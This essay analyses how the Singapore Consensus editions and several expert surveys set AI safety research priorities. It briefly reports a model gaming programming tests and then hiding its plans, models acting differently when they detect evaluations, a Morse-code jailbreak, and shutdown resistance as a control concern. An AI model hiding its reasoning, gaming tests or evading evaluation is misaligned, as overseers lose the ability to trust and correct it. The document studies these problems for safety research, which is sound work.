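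The full text of the Consensus describes no vote and sets no threshold of support for including an item. It also does not rank its research problems. Its section numbers do not indicate priority, since the introduction first lists the three areas as development, assessment and control, while the chapters begin with assessment. Some passages stress particular topics. For example, the Consensus calls assessing and forecasting AI's effects on society one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and it cites a survey that found too little work on deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods. But it never says that one problem should be funded before another. In the terms used so far, the document is a research agenda with unranked "priorities".

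The Singapore Consensus contains no minority statement and marks no item as disputed, but that does not mean everyone agreed. Contributors may have settled objections by rewording or dropping passages, and readers of the final version cannot tell how often this happened. Song and colleagues recommend the Delphi method as one way to collect expert judgements about risk, but they do not report using anything like it to choose the research priorities.

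Being named as a contributor also commits a person to less than a signature would. Signatories of the 2015 letter put their names to a statement, whereas the Consensus describes its contributors as the conference participants who took part in the process, so a listed researcher may not endorse every item. The Consensus also says that they contributed "in their individual capacities" and that their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. An OpenAI researcher's name on the list therefore does not commit OpenAI to funding or publishing anything.

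The list of names is still evidence that more than 100 well-informed people found the document acceptable as a whole. A contributor who found it seriously misleading could presumably have asked to come off the list, and many of these people had reputations to protect. But accepting the document as a whole doesn't mean that they all consider each problem in it worth funding.

### Risk assessment, development and control

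The Singapore Consensus sorts its research problems by when they arise in the life of an AI system rather than by which harm they address. This suits people who disagree about harms, because each can find their own concern at every stage.

Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. One method it covers is the uplift study, which measures how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing them with people who do not have the system. Some companies have used them to test whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In the same passage, Song and colleagues call for field tests of AI's effects on jobs, inequality, privacy, mental health and education. So someone worried about weapons and someone worried about inequality could both support the section, even if they wanted different studies.

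A more technical problem is how outsiders can test a company's model when neither side fully trusts the other. Ideally, a testing system would keep the evaluators from directly accessing the model's parameters, which are valuable and could be stolen. It would also keep the company from learning exactly which tests the evaluators ran, so that it could not prepare the model for them. Song and colleagues think researchers already know how to build such systems. The remaining work is to engineer them and decide how much access each type of test requires.

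The third problem is whether the tests measure what people think they measure. Different tests of a model's "values" can give very different results because of simple choices in experimental design. Tests can also miss things. One released model refused to explain how to build a bomb when asked in plain language but would do so when asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after the release.

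The development section covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to match, and check that it does. Specification is difficult because systems can satisfy the letter of an instruction without doing what was intended. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter their opinions. One model learned to pass programming tests without solving the underlying problems, and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. A specification must also account for people wanting different things. Song and colleagues call this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable" and suggest studying procedures for managing it, such as forms of voting.

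Another problem in this area is building safe open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often remove the refusals. Researchers want safeguards that survive such tampering, but Song and colleagues report that the best methods available in 2025 were very limited.

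Some researchers hope to check a finished system with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. A proof gives complete certainty only if its assumptions hold, and nobody could yet produce one that gave strong assurance about the behaviour of a leading model. Others study a model's internal workings, or build simplified models with a known flaw to test safety methods, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to test a treatment. If a method cannot find the planted flaw, researchers have little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

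Control covers monitoring a system once it is in use, stepping in when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Shutting down a system is hard if it runs in many places or is doing something critical, such as driving a car, that another system must then take over. Control also includes problems that no single developer can solve, such as identifying AI-generated images and keeping shared records of serious incidents. One subsection deals with future systems that might resist human control. Societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures and misuse that prevention did not stop, gets only a paragraph at the end.

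The boundaries between these areas are partly a matter of convention. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could come under development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system. People could agree that the filter needed work without agreeing on which area it belonged to.

### Choices that made agreement easier

The most important choice was to cover technical AI safety research and leave out research on policy. People who disagree about whether governments should license powerful models can still support better tests of those models. The 2015 priorities had included law, economics and weapons policy, so the 2025 document is considerably narrower. It is still partly political. One item is hardware that could help countries check whether others are keeping to an international agreement on AI. Designing it is an engineering problem, but few people would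 work on it if they were sure no such agreement should exist.

The focus on general-purpose AI narrowed the subject further. It would include a hiring tool built on a language model but exclude many of the simpler automated systems that decide who gets a loan or a benefit, as well as the formulas for kidney function that worried one of the Delphi panellists. Contributors did not have to weigh harms from those systems against harms from advanced AI, so part of the argument over risk never came up.

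Definitions could also have caused trouble, because the source frameworks used the same words in incompatible ways. Song and colleagues took what they call a "humble approach". They say their table of terms only explains how they use each one, and they do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's. For example, many definitions of "alignment" refer to an AI system's goals and values, but scientists do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals. The document therefore uses a working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which people can use whether or not they think AI systems have coherent goals. Sunstein's judges do much the same when they move from a disputed abstraction to something more specific.

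Song and colleagues also say that technical solutions are necessary for AI safety but not sufficient. This lets people who put more faith in regulation take part without appearing to accept that engineers can solve the problem alone. Calling technical solutions necessary rules out a few positions, such as the view that good laws would be enough, but almost anyone attending a technical safety meeting would already agree that they are necessary. The statement also leaves open how much priority technical research deserves relative to other approaches.

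Experts disagree most visibly about loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges this openly. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood but think the risk deserves attention because it would be so severe. The Singapore Consensus treats this disagreement as a reason for research into how to assess the risk. Sceptics and worried experts can both support that research without first agreeing on a probability, since sceptics may hope it will put the worry to rest and worried experts may expect it to prove the danger real.

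This is a sensible response if evidence can narrow the gap. It would work less well if the two sides read the same evidence differently, as the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study largely did. It also depends on the question being worth funding, which someone who thinks that talk of losing control distracts from present harms would dispute.

### Is it a list by overlap or by inclusion?

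Song and colleagues say they designed the document to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", which describes a list of only what everyone values. On the same page they say they tried to include suggestions for research topics from academia, industry and civil society, which sounds more like a list where a topic needs only one supporter.

The Singapore Consensus appears to be mostly inclusive in what it covers. Its three areas contain 13 numbered sections and dozens of separate problems, with 148 references. The problems range from large and familiar ones, such as making models resist malicious prompts, to those studied by small research programmes, such as the theory of how idealized agents would reason about morality and games. Several items come from the planning committee's own work. The document recommends Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system without goals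 of its own that would check the actions of other systems. It also recommends assistance games, an approach Russell helped develop in which a system has to work out what its user wants, and a research plan from an MIT group that includes Tegmark.

This is not improper, because a committee of leading researchers will naturally have worked on some of the problems it considers important. But each programme was probably included because somebody proposed it and nobody objected strongly enough to have it removed. It is unlikely that more than 100 people all came to the meeting convinced that every one of these programmes deserved support.

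The headings probably reflect what the contributors broadly agreed on, while the problems under them were probably included because some contributors proposed them. Nearly every contributor would agree that the world needs better ways to test AI systems, and perhaps that it needs secure ways for outsiders to run the tests. Agreement probably declines as the proposals become more specific. The items that Song and colleagues mark as areas of mutual interest, such as risk thresholds and shared incident records, may be exceptions, since the group chose them as work that even competitors would gain from sharing. This is an inference from the text, and confirming it would require asking the contributors about each item, which the process did not do.

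### What the organizers wanted it to do

The organizers wanted to record the agreement and to show that it existed. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the conference's page about the document, says that the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of technical research. The timing helps explain this aim. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and many people concluded that countries could not agree on AI safety. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had left a "misimpression" and that Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise. Xue called the document a promising sign in a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

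People at a meeting with this aim have a reason to leave out whatever would divide them. The document is therefore poor evidence of how much experts disagree, though the agreement it records may still be real. It is better evidence for the limited point that Chinese and American researchers, company scientists and government officials could still produce a common technical text, which was in some doubt after Paris.

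The Singapore government also had practical uses in mind. Opening the meeting, Teo, the country's minister for digital development and information, said participants were there "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". Teo complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers and hoped the meeting would help it do so. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, IMDA officials described the Consensus as a practical, shared research agenda that would also give countries, including the smaller ones in Southeast Asia, a common language for working together. They and the conference organizers call it a living document, which they intend to revise as the technology changes and people respond.

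Less than three weeks after publication, technical experts outlined the three areas to ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organizations at a closed roundtable chaired by Teo. *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025) records that the officials acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations, but it records no promise to follow the agenda.

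Later official descriptions have made stronger claims than the 2025 text supports. IMDA's page *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes the 2025 list as the research problems "considered to be of highest priority". Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed offers of funding for "global research projects prioritised through the Consensus". The contributors to the 2025 text did select some subjects over others, since they left out plenty of research, including all research on policy. But they did not compare the problems they selected, so the document would not help a funder who could afford only five of them decide which to fund.

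Some of the people involved seem to have recognized this gap. Sometime after the 2025 meeting, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited researchers, policy specialists and ethicists to an IMDA-supported workshop in Singapore. Participants were to discuss what the 2025 consensus had missed and what the next version should emphasize. The first question in the invitation, titled *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, was "which safety priorities matter most?"

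## What did the 2026 edition change, and did particular hazards return to the agenda?

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus avoided an argument over hazards by sorting research into the stages of an AI system's life. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep those stages but also pick out hazards they consider urgent and list research for each. They do not rank these hazards, although leaving others out is also a judgement about priority.

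### The second meeting

Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, up from 11 countries in 2025, and the organizers published the new edition in July. Much as in 2025, they sent a draft to a steering committee and all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors again took part as individuals, and again there is no record of a vote. This time the meeting lasted two days instead of one, and at least six weeks passed between the meeting and publication, compared with 12 days in 2025.

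The steering committee grew from eight members to 14. All eight members from 2025 stayed, and the newcomers included people from IMDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The wider group changed much more, with only about a fifth of the 94 people whom Bengio and colleagues list as ordinary contributors having also been on the 2025 list. A mostly new group therefore accepted much of the old text, which is some evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on who attended. The evidence would be stronger if the newcomers had started from scratch, but they commented on an existing document, and two of its three lead writers had also coordinated the writing in 2025.

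### Societal resilience and AI agents

The most visible change is a fourth research area, societal resilience, which had one paragraph at the end of the control chapter in 2025 and now has its own chapter. According to Bengio and colleagues, growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions show that prevention alone is not enough. For example, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who got a model to explain how to make a pathogen would still struggle to buy the materials.

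Some of the chapter covers topics that were classed as control research in 2025, such as tracing AI-generated images, identifying models and tracking computing hardware. The newer problems include developers' use of AI inside their own companies. Developers use their most capable models before releasing them, and they increasingly rely on these models to run safety tests and help build the next ones. Outsiders can see little of this. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to develop basic measures of it, such as the shares of research effort that come from people and from AI.

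The chapter also broadens the idea of technical research. Its goals include helping the public recognize scams and propaganda, and designing markets and reputation systems for AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision. Policy research officially remains out of scope, but economists and teachers could do much of this work.

A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents moves further from research priorities towards practices that companies can follow now. It sets out ten principles: least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checking an agent's behaviour as it works), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues supported these with practices that developers and regulators had arrived at independently.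 For interruptibility, European law requires a way to stop high-risk systems, a Chinese safety framework calls for "one-click control", and both OpenAI and Huawei hold that an agent must not be able to block its own shutdown. Such practices are better evidence of agreement than a list of names, because a company that follows the principle has to build a way to stop its agents. The report covers only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It leaves out agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, a danger experts disagree about much more.

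### How the hazards came back

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call three groups of research priorities "critical" because of what had happened over the previous year.

One group covers preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. New models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Increases this large usually start from a small base, so they are better evidence of how fast a problem is growing than of how big it is.

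Another group concerns open-weight models, which were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. Anyone who downloads such a model can still strip out its safeguards. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. Filtering the training data seems to work better. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to later training on such text as models protected after their initial training. It is still unclear which other abilities filtering would work for.

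The remaining group deals with AI that resists oversight. Some models can now detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes the results hard to trust. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned.

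A new note for policymakers then sorts the research under seven policy areas. Here are the stakes that Bengio and colleagues give for each, with one of the priorities they list:

| Policy area | What is at stake | One research priority |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Keeping tests and defences ahead of attackers | Tools that help defenders fix vulnerabilities faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Stopping models from advancing weapons development or giving novices such abilities | Uplift studies, paired with thresholds for unacceptable risk |
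| Child safety and image-based abuse | Getting fairly mature methods into use, with safeguards that are hard to remove | Shared filters that remove abuse material from training data |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Finding and preventing harm to users, especially vulnerable ones | Real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout |
| AI agents in the economy | Fixing reliability and security problems that hold back adoption | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
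| Open-weight models | Managing harms that cross borders and that nobody can reverse after release | Testing what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control | Keeping AI development controllable as developers automate their own oversight | Evaluations that still work when a model knows it is in a test |

Several of these hazards were already in the 2025 text. For example, it mentioned uplift studies for biological attacks as one kind of field test within a section on AI's effects on society. A health minister deciding what to fund would have had to search the whole document for relevant items. The new note collects the hazards in one place, which makes it more useful to governments and makes omissions easier to notice.

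### Do the seven areas amount to a ranking?

Unlike the risks in the Delphi study, the seven areas have no scores, and nothing suggests that cyber misuse is listed first because it matters most. The areas also differ in kind, since child sexual abuse is a harm, while open-weight models are a type of system that can contribute to many harms. In the area on agents, the main concern is that businesses are reluctant to adopt unreliable ones. Ranking the areas would require comparing slower adoption with a pandemic, which Bengio and colleagues do not attempt.

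But Bengio and colleagues still selected seven areas, and they describe the research in each as what "experts judge most urgent". This creates a crude two-level ranking, in which research in the note counts as more urgent than research left out. They do not explain how the experts reached this judgement. Mental health also has its own policy area but does not appear in the three critical groups, so a funder cannot tell whether it is a top priority or a slightly lower one.

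The note also covers most of the main report's research topics, citing 16 of the 21 numbered sections on them. The five it omits include those on truthfulness, mathematical guarantees of safety, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A government that relied only on the note would see little reason to fund interpretability. This omission may be an accident of the format, because interpretability could help with several hazards and so does not fit under any one of them. It still shows that sorting research by hazard favours work with a single obvious use.

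In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities". A few lines later they concede that not all contributors agree on how to prioritize the research objectives. Both statements can be true if "priorities" in the first means anything on the list. The contributors agreed on a list and on some reasons for urgency, but not on what to fund when there isn't enough money for everything.

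### Comparing the policy areas with experts' top concerns

The seven areas match only part of what worried experts most in the Delphi study. This table takes the five most common top concerns that Saeri and colleagues recorded and shows where each appears in the 2026 Consensus:

| Top concern | Share of experts | Matching policy area | Treatment in the main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Cyber misuse; biological and chemical security | Extensive |
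| Power centralization | 23.5% | None | Brief mentions |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | None | Detecting and labelling AI-generated content; public education |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Several | Extensive |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% | None | Brief mentions, mainly of misinformation and polarization |

Power centralization is the most striking gap, because it was the second most common concern. In the main report, Bengio and colleagues discuss it mostly as a consideration in releasing models, since open weights spread power more widely and keeping a very capable model closed could concentrate it. They also list market concentration among subjects for field tests, and note in the conclusion that better technical tools do little to check power. They discuss the related problem of people gradually losing influence to AI systems, but this differs from a few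 people or companies gaining too much influence. No section covers how researchers could measure or limit the concentration of power among people.

Inequality and employment get similar treatment. Both are listed as subjects for field tests, as they were in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues mention them again when explaining why AI's effects on society are hard to study. No research problem is specifically about discrimination. The closest passage is a warning that technical ways of building many viewpoints into AI can distract from "systematic biases and social power dynamics". The main report does not discuss AI's environmental effects. Yet power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm are three of the five risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with sensible countermeasures.

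The technical scope explains part of this. A monopoly has no technical fix, and measuring data centres' energy use is not usually considered AI safety research. But scope doesn't explain everything, because trials of mental-health effects and screening of DNA orders also go well beyond engineering AI systems, and both made the list. A more important reason may be that Bengio and colleagues chose their critical priorities by looking at developments over the past year. This method picks up sudden changes, such as a jump in cyber capabilities, but tends to miss hazards that build up slowly, even if they are larger. The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, but it finished before some of the new cyber capabilities appeared, so its members might have answered differently by May.

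The lists may also differ because different experts produced them, although the two documents share at least ten names, including Stephen Casper, one of the Consensus's lead writers. Some of the same people may therefore have worried about power centralization and contributed to an agenda that barely covers it. They could consistently do both, because a person can fear something without knowing what technical research would help. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that research on AI's effects on society is "greatly under-emphasized", but the policy note has no area where a funder could find most of those effects.

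### How stable was the list?

Comparing the two editions item by item is a rough test of how firm the agreement was. The table lists the main changes. Some dropped items still appear in a clause elsewhere or in the companion report, but no longer have their own entry on the agenda.

| Area | Kept | Added | Dropped as a separate item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Benchmarks, uplift studies, secure testing by outsiders, loss-of-control assessment | Models that recognize tests; estimating worst-case behaviour | The science of measurement |
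| Development | Specifying behaviour, resisting attacks, honesty, interpretability, mathematical verification | Full sections on open-weight models, agents, and interactions between agents | Editing specific facts or habits in a model; preventing others from copying a model by training on its outputs; deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods |
| Control | Hardware checks, monitoring, using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones | Checking AI systems that oversee other AI systems | Off-switches; containment; the theory of how to build agents that accept correction |
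| Societal resilience | Incident response; tracing content and models | Monitoring AI use inside developers; institutions for agents; public education about AI | No major item |

The broad headings barely changed in 14 months, but the specific problems under them changed a lot. We would expect this if the contributors had agreed mainly on the headings. If more than 100 experts had each considered every item in the 2025 list a priority, fewer items would probably have disappeared so soon without an explanation.

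The clearest example is deliberately flawed models, which the 2025 edition singled out as neglected and the 2026 edition left out. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether researchers had filled the gap or lost interest, or whether the report lacked space. Lack of space seems unlikely, since the main report's reference list grew from 148 entries to 273.

Continuity among the drafters may have mattered more. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all stayed on the committee, and the text still includes the approaches linked to them: "Scientist AI", assistance games, and the MIT group's plan to measure how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. These approaches may deserve to be included, but their continued presence is poor evidence that the wider group independently wanted them.

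Bengio and colleagues also removed two useful cautions. They cut the passage on how widely experts differ over loss of control, although the Delphi panel had disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe only months earlier. They also dropped the 2025 warning that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, and the new text calls better evaluations of these capabilities a shared global interest. Someone who read only the 2026 edition would probably overestimate how much experts agree about loss of control and how easily rivals could cooperate on dangerous tests.

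### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers could probably have avoided some recent incidents without new research, by using established methods such as further training, monitoring, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They conclude that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. They write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act.

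The new edition also strengthens the 2025 caveat about technical solutions, describing them as "far from sufficient", and calls for stronger incentives, accountability and reporting by developers. This brings it closer to the view of people who trust regulation more than engineering, although policy research remains outside its scope.

The admission also affects how funders should use the list. A hazard can be severe and urgent while more research on it would achieve little, because companies aren't yet using the tools that already exist. Child safety is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and name standardization and adoption among the main obstacles. A government that wanted fewer abuse images might therefore achieve more by requiring companies to use the filters they already have than by funding a slightly better one. Research could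 still make a large difference for open-weight models, because nobody yet has safeguards that reliably survive retraining.

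## What happens when experts are asked to rank research areas?

Experts who score research areas one at a time tend to rate tests and monitoring highly, and they disagree much more about how to make AI systems safer. The scores come from small groups and depend heavily on how the organizers define importance and cost. But the scores do rank the research areas, which the Singapore Consensus does not.

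### Scoring 105 research areas

The first attempt to have experts rank research areas across technical AI safety was *Expert Survey*, which Joe O'Brien and colleagues published in May 2025, the same month as the first Singapore Consensus. They divided the field into 105 research areas in 20 categories, such as robustness, fairness and cybersecurity, and left out policy research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

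Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

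The researchers then multiplied the two average ratings to get a score they called promise, which can be at most 25:

promise = average importance × average tractability

For example, nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models. Their averages were 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, and 4.67 × 4.22 ≈ 19.7, which put the area fourth. These were the top five:

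| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
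| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of these averages come from three or four ratings each, so the exact order means little. If a fourth person had given the top area a 3 for importance, it would have fallen to joint fourth. The broader pattern is more reliable. Nine of the 15 highest-scoring areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and three of the top 11 concern systems in which many AI agents interact. Areas of theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds scored near the bottom, although only three people rated each one.

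The choice of raters is a bigger problem than their number. For each area, the researchers mainly invited first authors of papers they had picked as examples of work in it. Respondents then chose which categories to rate, so the survey partly compares how enthusiastic specialists are about their own subjects. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how much this mattered. The selection also makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is one of the survey's headline results. Specialists don't always promote their own field, though. Those who chose to rate deep-learning theory gave one of its areas, the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions, an average importance of only 2.

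### How the budget affects the order

The definition of tractability favours research that $10 million can noticeably advance in two years. Controlling who can access a model's parameters, and through which interfaces, averaged 4.75 for importance, the joint third highest score in the survey, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th for promise. Securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software also scored higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.00).

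The researchers recognized this and listed such areas separately. They recommended larger programmes of two to five years for this kind of security work. A foundation with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could therefore accept the same ratings and sensibly fund different research.

Multiplying the averages causes another problem. Someone who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce severe harm gives both a 5, even if they expect one to save a hundred times as many lives as the other. The survey can separate areas experts consider useful from those they don't, but it is much less informative about how much more useful one area is than another.

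### Agreement on measuring danger and disagreement on removing it

The researchers also calculated the variance of each area's ratings, which is roughly their average squared distance from the mean. A low variance means that people gave similar ratings. Each figure below is the average of an area's variance for importance and its variance for tractability.

| Most agreement | Variance | Most disagreement | Variance |
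|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Building AI architectures whose safety people can verify | 2.80 |
| Security of systems with many agents | 0.34 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 2.56 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
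| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 0.47 | Making hardware resistant to tampering | 1.95 |

Experts agreed more on measuring danger than on removing it. The areas at the two extremes, detecting hidden abilities and verifiable architectures, also had more raters than most. Sixteen people rated the first, the most for any area, and 12 rated the second.

An average close to 5 leaves little room for ratings to spread, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. The variance in importance ratings for detecting hidden abilities was less than a fifth of the maximum possible given its average rating. For verifiable architectures, it was more than three-quarters of the maximum for that area's average, so many raters were near opposite ends of the scale.

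The pattern has exceptions. Respondents agreed about checking whether interpretability methods work but were divided over the detailed analysis of a model's internal features. They also disagreed about building monitoring into hardware, which is a form of measurement, and agreed about security for systems with many agents, which is at least partly about preventing harm.

Experts may find it easier to agree on measurement partly because a test can be useful to people with different theories of how AI will go wrong. A plan to build verifiable systems is useful only if researchers can write down what "safe" means and prove that a large, complicated system meets that description. People who doubt that they can do either have little reason to fund the plan, however much they fear the danger.

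The survey's wording may also have helped. It asked whether $10 million would produce "measurable advancements", and progress is easier to demonstrate for a new test than for a new theory of safe design.

However, a test that shows a model can help someone make a weapon reduces harm only if the developer then fixes the model, restricts it or doesn't release it. The survey's definition of importance assumes that people will use the resulting solutions, so respondents could agree that a test was important without agreeing on what to do when a model failed it.

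### How a view about risk enters the ranking

The survey's definition of importance includes a judgement about which harms count, even though the survey did not ask experts to rank AI's dangers. The threshold is more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, so research that spared a million people a humiliating or unfair decision might not meet it. Work on fairness could still qualify, because biased medical software can kill people. But respondents would have to express its value in deaths or dollars, which leaves out much of what concerns the people who study it.

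The threshold is reasonable for a funder who wants to prevent disasters, but the researchers acknowledge that any definition would affect the results. A different definition would have produced a different ranking, even from the same 53 people with the same beliefs about AI.

The survey cannot show where fairness research would have ranked, because too few people rated it. The researchers excluded every area with two or fewer ratings for either importance or tractability. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The absence of bias detection from the published ranking therefore doesn't mean that experts placed it below the 76 areas that remained.

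One of the missing areas is reducing the concentration of power in AI, which the survey classed under accountability. Power centralization was the second most common top concern in the 2026 Delphi study. Another missing area is testing whether AI can automate AI research. Such automation is a central worry for many people in the AI safety community, so the missing areas are not all the concerns of one camp.

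It is unclear why so few people rated these areas. The researchers say they spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, and in February 2025 they contacted 45 more experts in those with few responses. They suggest that the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in their own field. The invitation's emphasis on severe harm may also have put off some researchers who study bias, but the survey has no data on people who did not reply. (The division between the two communities could have contributed as well.)

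Subjects related to ethics ranked high when people rated them. Managing conflicts between different values came tenth, with a promise score of 18, and aligning AI with a variety of people's values came 19th. Only four people rated each, but these results are a reason not to assume that ethics lacks ratings because experts consider such questions unimportant.

### When the most important research is the hardest

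A second project used a different method and a narrower subject. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts about protecting AI systems from theft and attack, containing AI agents, and using AI in cyberdefence. The security company Irregular and the research organization RAND led the project. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 possible projects at a workshop. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the teams already working on it. They combined the three figures as follows:

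cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project that someone is thinking of funding. If three teams already work on a problem, the formula assumes that a fourth would contribute a quarter of the total value. Here are five of the results:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
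| Confidential computing (hardware that protects a model while it runs) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The most cost-effective project, the resource hub, scored less than a fifth as high for importance as the deterrence strategy. Only auditing protocols scored in the top ten on both measures. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

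The respondents to *Expert Survey* reached a similar conclusion about security, rating confidential computing 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. This agreement between different groups, who answered differently worded questions, is stronger evidence than the exact position of any item in either ranking.

A single list of "priorities" can mislead a funder. A small charity might do the most good by building a resource hub, even though experts don't consider it especially important. But if every funder reasoned this way, nobody would fund confidential computing.

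### What a five-point scale can hide

A rating of 5 can cover very different amounts of value, which Gekker and colleagues tried to account for. Before averaging, they converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the descriptions that raters had seen beside each number. One rating of 5 therefore added as much to a project's total as ten ratings of 4.

This conversion helped put the deterrence strategy first. Assuming people gave whole-number ratings, a reader can work them out from the published figures. Of the nine people who rated the strategy, four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.0 on the original scale. Confidential computing came fourth despite a higher average of 4.36, from four 5s and seven 4s.

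The two orders reflect different interpretations by the organizers of the same expert opinions, and which is better depends on what the raters meant by their scores. If they meant that a 5 has ten times as much value as a 4, the conversion makes sense, because a few projects could be worth far more than the rest. If they meant that a 5 is only a bit better than a 4, the ordinary average is better.

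The organizers' interests are another reason for caution. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications scored second and third highest for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for any sign that it had affected the method or the recommendations. The conflict does not show that the raters were biased, but it would be useful for people who don't sell audits to repeat the exercise.

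The ratings also complicate the finding that experts agree more about measuring danger than about removing it. The raters agreed unusually well on the importance of confidential computing, a protective measure, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.52, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. They agreed less on auditing protocols, at 1.10, and red-teaming specifications, at 1.22.

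The comparison is inexact because these figures cover only importance, and experts who value testing may still doubt that a written specification would improve it. Confidential computing is also a more familiar kind of engineering than building AI systems that can be proven safe. Experts may agree most readily on work with a clear product, which includes many tests and some protections. Both studies had so few raters that this is only a plausible guess.

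### Choosing between individual proposals

Experts who agree on broad areas may still disagree about particular projects. The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models can judge safety research. The study first had to establish what human researchers thought, and found that they disagreed a great deal.

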